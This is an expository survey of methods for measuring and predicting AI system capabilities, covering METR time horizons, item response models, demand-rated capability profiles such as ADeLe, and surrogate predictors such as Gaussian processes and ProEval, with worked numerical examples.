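Ability scores such as 0.3 or 1.2 mean little to anyone outside the study that produced them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead expresses ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, and an AI system's horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

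The formula, as METR (2026) gives it, is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human completion time, h is the system's horizon and β is a slope. This resembles the two-parameter model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the slope belongs to the system and not to the item, and the difficulty comes from people and not from source systems. METR can therefore fit each system on its own. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of only 1.2 hours.

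The task suite behind the early-2026 figures has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR timed skilled professionals on most of them and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, but relied on an expert's estimate of the time for 29%.

In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. She says it is so wide because the task suite is nearly saturated, which makes it hard to tell high levels of capability apart. Intervals for METR's estimates often extend a factor of two in each direction. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities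 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), who cites The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better. Failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% later. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

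Errors in the human times also affect the horizon estimates. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is much better established than any one system's horizon.

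In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether the time a human takes to do a task is a good proxy for its difficulty. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

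### Whether systems find the same items hard

Fixed difficulties are useful only if a new system finds roughly the same items hard as the source systems did. Some of the best evidence that this can hold comes from She and Lin, who applied the questions and difficulties chosen for their agent, unchanged, to 299 runs of five other families of agents with different tools and models. With 200 questions, the average error of the blended score was 1.47 points, compared with 1.40 for the original agent.

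This shows that the estimated totals carried over, but not that every item is equally hard for every agent, because errors on individual items can cancel in a total. The model also had to predict only 319 of the 519 results, because the other 200 were observed directly.

Item-level results fit the assumption less well. Balkır and colleagues remove items on which weaker models tend to score higher than stronger ones. This is sensible if the items are faulty, but it may also discard evidence that a weaker model has an unusual strength.

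In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success, was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but that chance mostly reflects which task it gets, as with System A in the first section. Across all the systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one system on one task all had the same result in 83% of cases. A model that treats runs as independent and measures difficulty only by human time would predict about 60%. Part of the gap is because some tasks are harder for every system than others of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian also allow runs to be correlated even after each task is given its own difficulty, since one ability per system and one difficulty per task do not fully describe how a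 system does on a task.

A one-number model can be badly wrong about a system with an unusual pattern of strengths. Suppose half of a benchmark is arithmetic, which the source systems found easy (difficulty −1), and half is legal questions, which they found hard (difficulty 1). A new system gets 30% of the arithmetic and 90% of the legal questions right. Its overall score is 60%, which corresponds to an ability of about 0.5. At that ability, the Rasch model predicts 82% on arithmetic and 38% on law. These predictions average to the correct overall score, but each is off by 52 percentage points.

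If the evaluator had tested only arithmetic, even the predicted total would be wrong. A score of 30% on arithmetic implies an ability of about −1.8, which predicts 5% on law and 18% overall. More arithmetic answers would only make the evaluator more confident in this prediction. Testing both halves and comparing the predicted and observed scores on each would reveal the error.

Opus 4.6 is a real example on a smaller scale. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other systems changed by only 5–10%. The difference came almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which come from a machine-learning research benchmark and require the system to optimise something. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation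 in general. Neither horizon is wrong, but users with optimisation work should expect different results from users with other work.

Such differences also affect comparisons between leading systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one ability scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

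### What more dimensions cost

A model with more abilities could represent such systems, but the evaluator would have to estimate more parameters for each item. A Rasch item has one parameter, while an item in a model with fifteen abilities has sixteen. Each item's parameters have to be estimated from the source systems' results on that item, so adding items to the benchmark doesn't make the estimates more precise. Even in the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at best about 2/√n with n source systems, which is 0.5 with sixteen systems and 0.2 with a hundred. Near-copies of one system add less precision than the same number of unrelated systems, because they tend to pass and fail the same items.

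Estimating several abilities also requires more answers from the new system. In the worked example, three answers barely narrowed the range for one ability and were too few to estimate two separately. If none of the tested items requires an ability, the posterior for that ability is close to the prior.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether the extra abilities improve predictions. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate single ability for each of their six benchmarks, because multidimensional models and one ability shared by all six both gave worse results. With 287 earlier runs of their agent, She and Lin compared the Rasch model with a multidimensional one in a procedure that chooses each question based on the previous answers. With 100 questions, the average error was 2.92 points for the Rasch model and 1.97 for the multidimensional one. But when they used the multidimensional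 item parameters to choose a fixed set of questions, the results were often worse than with difficulty alone. They suggest that runs of a single agent may contain too few distinct patterns of success and failure to estimate those parameters well.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a single ability for each system but estimates it from the length of the written reasoning as well as the answers. Among more than 80 language models on four mathematics benchmarks, the more able ones tended to write more. Length therefore helps to estimate a model's ability, and the method predicted unseen answers better than the standard one. The evaluator must be able to see how much the system wrote, and the method could overestimate a new system that is verbose without being able.

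Even with enough source systems, fitting a multidimensional model doesn't show which skill each ability represents. The predictions depend on the abilities only through their weighted sum, so an evaluator can rotate the axes, adjusting abilities and discriminations together, without changing any probability. One version might seem to have a "mathematics" axis and a "language" axis, while an equally good version has two mixtures of them. The predictions may be accurate, but a user can't tell from the coordinates what the system is bad at.

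## Capability profiles inferred from what tasks demand

An evaluator can name the capabilities first, instead of extracting several abilities from the results of many source systems and then guessing what each one means. Someone rates how much of each capability every task demands, and the evaluator looks for the capability levels that best explain which tasks the system passes and fails. The ratings replace the difficulties that item response theory estimates from source systems, so the evaluator can infer several capabilities from one system's results. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) develops a general form of this method, called the measurement layout.

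### Tasks that differ in a single demand

The main example is an agent in a simulated arena, where a reward lies behind one of three walls. The agent has to understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. It also has to remember which wall hides the reward and find its way there over ramps. If it fails, any of the three capabilities could be missing. But if the agent does well on other tasks with difficult routes and on others that test memory, the likely cause is a lack of object permanence.

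Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on difficult routes with the reward in view, 90% of the time on memory tasks with nothing hidden, and 10% of the time when the reward is hidden. If the hidden-reward task needs navigation, memory and object permanence, its success rate is roughly the product of one factor for each. Then 0.1 = 0.9 × 0.9 × x, where x is the factor for object permanence, so x is about 0.12. Without the memory tasks, the evaluator would know only that the factors for memory and object permanence multiply to about 0.11, and either capability could be the weak one.

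A measurement layout expresses this reasoning as a network of formulas that calculates the probability of success from demands and capabilities. The designer multiplies the factors when a task needs every capability and adds them when one capability can substitute for another. The layout can also include biases, such as a preference for turning left, and a noise level for failures that nothing else explains.

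Burden and colleagues first fitted a layout to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics contest, using 69 tasks that varied the reward's size, distance and direction. One agent, Juohmaru, succeeded on 54% of the tasks and did worse as rewards became smaller and more distant. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so 69 tasks gave only a rough estimate. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout still predicted results on held-out tasks better than each agent's average success rate did.

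Nobody knows the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers also ran a blind test. One team created 30 synthetic agents and simulated their results on object-permanence tasks, and a second team inferred the agents' profiles without knowing how they worked. The second team described about 75% of them correctly, and was especially good at finding the cause when an agent had a single weakness. It failed to identify the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible.

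The typical error for object permanence was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features that the layout included. One of the other agents had object permanence only in tasks with cups. Platforms appeared in every other object-permanence task, and the layout had no variable for task type, so its estimates indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and was also bad at handling platforms. Triangulation can therefore attribute failures to the wrong capability when the list of demands omits something that matters.

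### From margins to a probability

Designing a layout by hand takes detailed knowledge of the tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use one formula for every item instead. Raters score each item's demand D for each capability from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very high). The system has a level c for each capability on the same scale, and its margin is the difference:

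m = c − D.

The calculation ignores any capability that an item doesn't need. The scale is logarithmic. The underlying capability is eᶜ and the underlying difficulty is eᴰ, so each extra level of demand makes the item about 2.7 times as difficult.

An item with several demands has several margins, and the model has to pool them into one number, z. One rule takes their mean:

z = α + mean(m).

The other rule, the soft minimum, gives more weight to the lowest margins:

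z = α − (1/τ) · log(mean(e^(−τm))).

α is an intercept that raises or lowers the chance of success on every item, and τ sets how much the weakest capability matters. The soft minimum approaches the mean margin as τ approaches zero, and the lowest margin as τ becomes very large. The probability of success is σ(z), where σ is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model.

Suppose an item demands planning at level 3 and language at level 1, and α is 0. System P has planning level 2 and language level 4, so its margins are −1 and 3. System Q has planning level 4 and language level 2, so both its margins are 1.

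| System | Margins (planning, language) | Mean | Soft minimum, τ = 1 | Lowest margin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1, 3 | 73% | 42% | 27% |
| P with one more level of language | −1, 4 | 82% | 42% | 27% |
| P with one more level of planning | 0, 3 | 82% | 66% | 50% |
| Q | 1, 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Under the mean rule, P's language skill compensates for its poor planning, so P and Q have the same chance of success. Under the soft minimum, planning is a bottleneck for P, so better language skill hardly helps, while better planning raises P's chance of success from 42% to 66%.

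The bottleneck weakens as the number of demands grows, because the formula averages over them. With six demands, one margin at −1 and the other five at 3, the soft minimum with τ = 1 gives 67%, compared with 91% for the mean and 27% for the lowest margin alone. Items in the study have about six demands on average, so its setting of τ = 1 lets high margins compensate a good deal for a low one.

The evaluator infers a profile by applying Bayes' rule to the formula and the observed results. Prunty and colleagues give each capability a normal prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.8, and α a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. With eight capabilities and an intercept, even a coarse grid of five values each would have nearly two million cells, so they use an algorithm that samples combinations of values in proportion to their posterior probability. The average of the samples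 is the estimate, and their spread gives the credible interval.

### Eight capabilities from 19,535 items

The researchers began with 18 capabilities, including working memory and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want), and collected items from 22 benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated every item for every capability. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for two of the capabilities, so the researchers dropped them and kept the other 16.

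Many of the 16 capabilities tended to occur together, because a hard item often needs several at once. An evaluator cannot separate two capabilities if the tasks always demand both at similar levels, so capabilities with closely matching demands were merged, leaving eight. "Information integration and control", for example, combines working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and pattern recognition. Merging makes the profile more stable, but the user can no longer tell from a low score which of the four is weak.

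They then ran six systems from Google and OpenAI on the final set of 19,535 items. The table gives averages over the six systems.

| Capability | Share of items that need it | Accuracy on those items | Estimated level | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 | 0.37 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 | 0.42 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 | 0.38 |
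| Information integration and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 | 0.38 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 | 0.39 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 | 0.19 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 | 0.15 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Accuracy by category would have shown little of this. The systems scored a similar 59.0% on items that need semantic memory and 56.8% on items that need instrumental reasoning (working out how objects and actions can bring about a result), because these are mostly the same items. Yet the estimated levels for the two abilities differ by more than four. The model infers this gap from how success changes with the whole pattern of demands, so the estimate depends heavily on the ratings and the pooling rule.

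An evaluator whose robot can make only fifty runs, or whose software agent needs an hour per task, cannot collect close to 19,535 results. Even with that many, some of the estimates remain uncertain.

Language is the clearest case. Every item requires it, but 97% of items require it only at level 1 or 2. Success on these items shows only that a system well above level 2 has enough language ability for them. Its exact level has almost no effect on the soft minimum, so the posterior stays wide. GPT-5-nano's estimated language level is 2.22, close to the demands tested, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.52, so its 95% interval covers about two levels. More items at levels 1 and 2 would narrow this interval very slowly, but items that demand language at level 4 would narrow it quickly.

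Five of the six systems have semantic memory estimates between 5.7 and 6.3, although no item in the battery reaches level 5 on any of the eight capabilities. These extrapolated estimates are good evidence that factual memory seldom limited these systems' performance, but weak evidence of how the systems would do on level-5 questions.

### Recovering known profiles

Before profiling real systems, Prunty and colleagues tested whether the method could recover known profiles. They drew 20 synthetic agents from the prior, simulated their answers to the battery, and compared the inferred capabilities with the true ones. They repeated this for several values of τ, adjusting the intercept each time so that the agents succeeded on 60% of items on average.

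Under the mean rule, the correlation between true and inferred levels was only 0.61 for information integration and control, 0.67 for language and 0.73 for semantic memory. Almost every item needs all three abilities, and the mean rule depends only on the sum of their levels. A system with language level 4 and semantic memory level 3 therefore gets the same predictions as one with the reverse on every item that needs both, whatever the demand levels. Only items that need one ability without the other can distinguish the two systems.

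The soft minimum can separate them because the weakest capability varies with the items' demands. With τ = 1, the three correlations rose to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.92. The correlation for instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76, but the average over all eight capabilities rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The average error was 0.34 of a level, using nearly 20,000 answers. That is roughly half the error of about 0.64 from guessing the prior mean for every agent.

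The intercept α caused a more serious problem, because adding one level to every capability and subtracting one from α leaves every prediction unchanged. When each agent had its own intercept, the inferred overall level therefore had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true level. When all the agents shared one intercept, the correlation rose to 0.98. The inferred shape of the profile, meaning each capability relative to the agent's own average, had a correlation of 0.92 with the true shape in both cases.

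In this model, one system's results can therefore be enough to show its relative strengths and weaknesses, but not its overall level, which depends on the other systems in the analysis. Prunty and colleagues warn that adding or removing systems may shift all the levels, so users should not compare levels from separate analyses.

The recovery test also assumes that the model is correct, because the researchers used the same formula to generate the answers and to interpret them. They acknowledge this and leave the question of whether real systems follow the same pooling rule to future work. They chose τ = 1 because it made the profiles easier to recover, which is not evidence that capabilities combine this way.

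The synthetic agents' capability levels also covered a narrower range, from about 1.1 to 4.6. The estimates for the real systems run from −0.5 to 6.3, and 18 of the 48 fall outside the synthetic range. Capabilities were also more strongly correlated in the posteriors for the real systems. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest absolute correlation between two capabilities was 0.88, so the data determined a combination of those two much more precisely than either one alone. The recovery figures are therefore probably too optimistic for real systems.

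### ADeLe and its assessor

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rating method that Prunty and colleagues adapted. Its set of tests, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rated on 18 demand scales from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical and spatial reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, so a high rating makes a memorised answer less likely. Volume reflects how long the question takes to complete, which accounts for questions that are hard only because they combine many easy steps, such as ten simple additions that must all be right.

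ADeLe estimates each ability separately, without a pooling rule. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, the evaluator keeps only the questions on which no other demand exceeds the demand for natural science. The evaluator then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate at each level, and the ability is the level at which the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3. The estimate requires no data from other systems, and it depends much less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama answered 62% of the selected questions correctly, and adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would push that below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. However, most of the data go unused, since only about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions qualified.

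To predict whether a system will succeed at a task, Zhou and colleagues use an assessor, a separate model trained on that system's past results. Its inputs are the task's 18 demand ratings and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can learn relationships that a margin formula would rule out. They built one for each of 15 language models and measured how well each assessor ranked successes above failures (AUROC, as in the propensity study) and its calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates.

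On new questions from familiar tasks, the random forest using the ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text matched the AUROC, but its calibration error was 0.04. It also took about 300 hours to train for each system, compared with 4 seconds for the random forest once the ratings were available. On tasks absent from the training data, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.79 and about 0.08 for the fine-tuned model. The ratings therefore mainly made the predicted probabilities more accurate and did little to improve the ranking of questions.

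On entirely new benchmarks, the random forest's AUROC fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose to 0.04. Most of the decline came from the reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in the data. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands and contain few questions that the best models get wrong. The researchers expect broader coverage to improve both figures, but this is still a hypothesis. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the AUROC is likely to be closer to 0.75 than to 0.84.

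### Where layouts predicted no better than regression

Rated demands worked less well in a contest of social skills. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that haggled over fruit, organised strikes and chose pubs with friends in text-based simulations. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in the code around it. Before the contest, the designers tagged each environment with the abilities they thought it needed, such as persuasion or negotiation. The researchers later used these tags as demands, together with the environment and the agent's role.

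Measurement layouts predicted the held-out scores about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. All three generally did better than a baseline that always predicted the agent's average score in the training data, but for some agents none of them did. Smith and colleagues published ability profiles only for agents whose layout explained at least 35% of the variation in held-out scores. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the published profiles cover only the agents whose scores the layouts predicted relatively well.

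The demands in this study were much cruder than ADeLe's. A tag records whether a situation needs persuasion but not how much, so the layout had no range of levels on which to locate an agent. The researchers also kept only the tags that went with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a task harder, but this partly fits the list of demands to the results it is supposed to explain. The Concordia study is therefore weak evidence against layouts with graded ratings, but good evidence that attaching named abilities to a task doesn't by itself improve predictions.

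In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) defend layouts by arguing that prediction is only half of their purpose. Regression coefficients change with the mix of tasks, so they do not measure a stable property of the system. A tree-based model may predict success at low and high levels of a demand but failure in between, which is hard to interpret as a capability.

Tešić and colleagues applied layouts to Melting Pot, an earlier cooperation contest, and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in situations that needed no cooperative abilities. The organisers had reported that the winner used hard-coded rules for particular environments. Together, these suggest that at least one leading team did well without being good at cooperation, which the ranking alone would not have shown. They recommend demand ratings that overlap less and leave fewer gaps.

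Their defence is reasonable, but if a layout predicts no better than a regression, the results give no special reason to believe its explanation of why the system fails. A direct test would be to change only the demand that, according to the layout, causes the failures and see whether success changes by the predicted amount.

### Demand ratings made by language models

Paying people to rate hundreds of thousands of demands would have cost too much, so both large studies used language models. Prunty and colleagues argue that using models to judge the difficulty of questions that test models is not circular, because the rater and the system under test do different jobs. The rater applies definitions and examples written by human experts, and earlier research had found that language models agree well with experts at this kind of work. For ADeLe, five people compared their ratings of a sample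 of questions and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with that consensus was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The models that rate the demands are not fully separate from the models being evaluated. GPT-4o is one of the 15 models that ADeLe evaluated, and Gemini 3 Flash is one of the six that Prunty and colleagues profiled. A model that overlooks a difficulty in a question might both underrate the demand and get the answer wrong. GPT-4o's successes were the easiest to predict in the ADeLe data, but this was also true for the two predictors that used only the text of the questions, so its own ratings were probably not the reason.

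Disagreement between raters is a bigger concern. In Prunty and colleagues' data, the correlation between the two models' ratings was 0.81 for theory of mind but only 0.38 for mental simulation and 0.39 for working memory. Most ratings fall within a narrow range, so the two models can often be within one level of each other even when their ratings correlate poorly. The researchers point out that the models were this close on at least 74% of items even on the weaker scales, but the two capabilities they excluded for lack of agreement reached 79% and 82%.

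The model treats the averages of the two sets of ratings as exact, so its credible intervals leave out any error in the ratings. If both raters underestimate a demand on many items, the estimated capability will be too low, and more answers will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

A more basic difficulty is that the rating scales describe what a task demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and practised skills, while an AI system may succeed by matching patterns from its training data. A rating could therefore be accurate for people but a poor guide to what the system needs. Prunty and colleagues accept that better ratings cannot solve this problem, and that researchers will have to compare the profiles with how systems perform in use.

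## Predicting success task by task

An evaluator can also predict success without naming any capabilities. The evaluator places every task in a space where similar tasks lie close together, tests the system on a few of them, and estimates its success rate on the rest from the nearest results. The statistical model that makes these estimates is called a surrogate, a substitute that takes less computation than running the system. It requires a good measure of similarity between tasks, but no theory of what each task demands.

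### The Gaussian process

The best-known surrogate is the Gaussian process. It assumes that similar tasks have similar success rates, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the tasks already tried. The evaluator chooses a prior mean for the success rate and a formula, the kernel, for how strongly the success rates of two tasks vary together. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

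where s is the prior standard deviation and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Tasks one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and tasks three length scales apart have a correlation of 0.01.

Suppose a robot clears a table of four dishes in 18 of 20 trials and a table of twelve dishes in 6 of 20. The evaluator wants to predict its success with eight. The prior mean is 50%, the prior standard deviation is 30 percentage points, the length scale is four dishes, and each observed rate has a sampling error of about 10 points. Each observed rate then has a variance of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. The kernel gives a covariance of 0.012 between the two observed rates, and of 0.055 between each of them and the unknown rate. Because eight is exactly halfway, the general formulas reduce to

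mean = 0.5 + 0.055/(0.10 + 0.012) × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.60

variance = 0.09 − 2 × 0.055²/(0.10 + 0.012) = 0.036.

The 0.4 and −0.2 are the differences between the observed rates and the prior mean. The same calculation gives the following predictions for other numbers of dishes.

| Dishes | Predicted success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (tested) | 86% | 9 points |
| 8 | 60% | 19 points |
| 12 (tested) | 33% | 9 points |
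| 16 | 37% | 24 points |
| 24 | 50% | 30 points |

The predicted success rate rises again beyond twelve dishes because the model returns to its prior mean far from the data. The robot is unlikely to do better with 24 dishes than with 12, but nothing in this kernel makes the predicted rate fall as dishes are added. An evaluator who knows that more dishes make the task harder can choose a prior mean that falls as the number of dishes grows.

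The length scale matters even more. The standard deviation at eight dishes would be 30 points with a length scale of two dishes and 9 points with a length scale of eight. The evaluator cannot tell from two results which length scale is right, so has to learn it from more tasks or from other systems.

Other surrogates sometimes work better than a Gaussian process. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared several on the results of robot control programs. An ensemble of neural networks reduced prediction error fastest. The Gaussian process was competitive on prediction error but not on a score that also penalises misjudged uncertainty.

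### Attributes as coordinates

A plain Gaussian process can predict impossible success rates. In the example, its 95% interval for four dishes runs from 67% to 104%. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) introduced an early system for testing image classifiers, the Attributed Accuracy Assay, that avoids this problem. The system describes each image by attributes, such as whether the person is young or wears glasses. Twelve yes-or-no attributes give 4,096 combinations, and the evaluator wants to know the classifier's accuracy on each, but many have few or no labelled images.

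The method models each combination's accuracy with a Beta distribution. One Gaussian process sets the distribution's mean, and another sets its scale, which is the sum of the two Beta parameters and reflects the amount of evidence. Beta(9,3), for example, has a scale of 12.

In this basic version, the scales came out nearly equal even when one combination had many times more images than another, so the researchers added a term that ties the scales to the numbers of images. Combinations with very few images also made the accuracy surface look rougher than it was. If a combination has fewer than five images, the final version therefore averages its results with those of its three nearest neighbours.

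The researchers tested the method with 2,000 labelled images on two gender classifiers and two animal classifiers. They compared it with a baseline that assigned the classifier's overall accuracy to every combination. On the 50 combinations where each classifier was least accurate, the full method cut the squared error by 31% to 52%. Over all combinations, it cut the error by about 13% to 17% for three classifiers and raised it by 17% for the fourth. Without the two corrections, the average error was higher than the baseline's for three of the four. Smoothing therefore helped mainly to locate weak spots, and the results depended heavily on the details of the model. The test left out combinations with fewer than five images in the whole pool, because their true accuracy was unknown.

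### Written descriptions as coordinates

Someone has to choose the attributes, which is hard for a field as broad as mathematics. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) uses text descriptions instead. Its system, Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), has a language model divide a field into narrow capabilities, describe each one, and write test problems with solutions. For mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini produced 78 capabilities and 8,529 problems, about 109 per capability. Of 180 problems checked by hand, the automatic check had accepted 159, one of them by mistake.

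An embedding model then turns each description into a list of 512 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. ACE reduces each list to two coordinates, so that every capability is a point on a plane, and fits a Gaussian process to the tested system's scores. The researchers call the resulting surface the capability function and assume it is smooth.

They tried this on o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with half of the capabilities for training and half for testing. The Gaussian process started with the scores on two training capabilities, and its error on the test half fell as more were added one at a time. But the experiment compared two rules for choosing the next capability, so it doesn't show whether the map predicts better than o3-mini's average score would. They also showed that capabilities from the same area of mathematics lie close together on the map. This is evidence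 that the map groups similar descriptions, but not that o3-mini scores similarly on those capabilities.

ACE uses few points, but each one is an average over about 109 problems, so scoring 39 capabilities takes more than 4,000 answers.

### Earlier systems' results as coordinates

Where results from earlier systems exist, *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google DeepMind, measures how similar two questions are by whether the same systems tended to fail both. It doesn't rely on how alike the questions look, because similar-looking questions can be hard for different systems, and a system can fail two questions that seem unrelated.

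Suppose four earlier systems, W, X, Y and Z, have answered four questions. W and X failed questions 1 and 2, Y and Z failed question 3, and W and Y failed question 4. Every question has a failure rate of 50%. Across the four systems, question 1 has a variance of 1/3, and its covariance is 1/3 with question 2, −1/3 with question 3 and zero with question 4. If a new system fails question 1, and the noise variance is 0.1, its predicted chance of failing question 2 is

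0.5 + (1/3)/(1/3 + 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.88.

The predicted chance of failing question 3 falls to 0.12, and the chance for question 4 stays at 0.5. The average of these predictions over a whole benchmark is the estimated failure rate. For questions that no earlier system has answered, ProEval uses embeddings of their text.

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on nine datasets, with results from 16 models. In the main comparison, they estimated the failure rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on each dataset from 1% of the questions. The average error across the datasets was 6.7 percentage points with a plain random sample. With similarity based on earlier results, it was 1.5 points, or 1.9 when ProEval had no past results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With similarity based on the text, it was 10.6 points, or 7.3 after the researchers tuned the embeddings on past results. On the four datasets where they counted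 samples, other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many samples as ProEval to come within one point of the true rate.

ProEval often reached that accuracy after one or two answers. Because so few answers contain little information about the new system, most of the accuracy must come from data from earlier systems. It therefore depends on how closely those systems resemble the new one. In a test with a single source model, the error was below one point between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, but above ten points when the source was the smaller Gemma 3 12B. ProEval reduces this risk by grouping models by their results on other benchmarks and using only sources from the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate.

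A new system that is stronger than all its predecessors is especially hard to predict. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) took source models from the weaker part of a ranking and tested several estimation methods on the top 30%. All but one of the methods that relied on the source models did worse than the average of a random sample. The exception, which uses the observed answers to correct the model's predictions, was not clearly better than random sampling.

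ProEval also searches for failures by picking questions that the Gaussian process predicts the system will fail, preferring those with the most uncertain predictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the questions that one version chose from StrategyQA, a test of reasoning about everyday facts, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it failed 30% of the chosen questions and 7% of the random ones. This version measured similarity between questions by their text, which gives poor estimates of the average but can still help find failures.

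The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro write new questions modelled on the likely failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 28% of the new mathematics questions, compared with 7% of those written without guidance. Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the reference answers, and 90% of them were correct in a hand-checked sample of 80 generated questions from the different methods.

### A hundred answers as a description of a system

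Each assessor that Zhou and colleagues trained predicts the successes of one system and needs many results from it. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, instead trained one generic assessor on the results of many earlier systems. To add a new system, the evaluator runs it on a fixed reference set of 100 questions and records which ones it passes. The assessor combines these results with an embedding of any other question, or with that question's similarity to the reference questions, and outputs the probability that the system will answer it correctly. Unlike a Rasch model, it can predict success on questions that no earlier system has answered.

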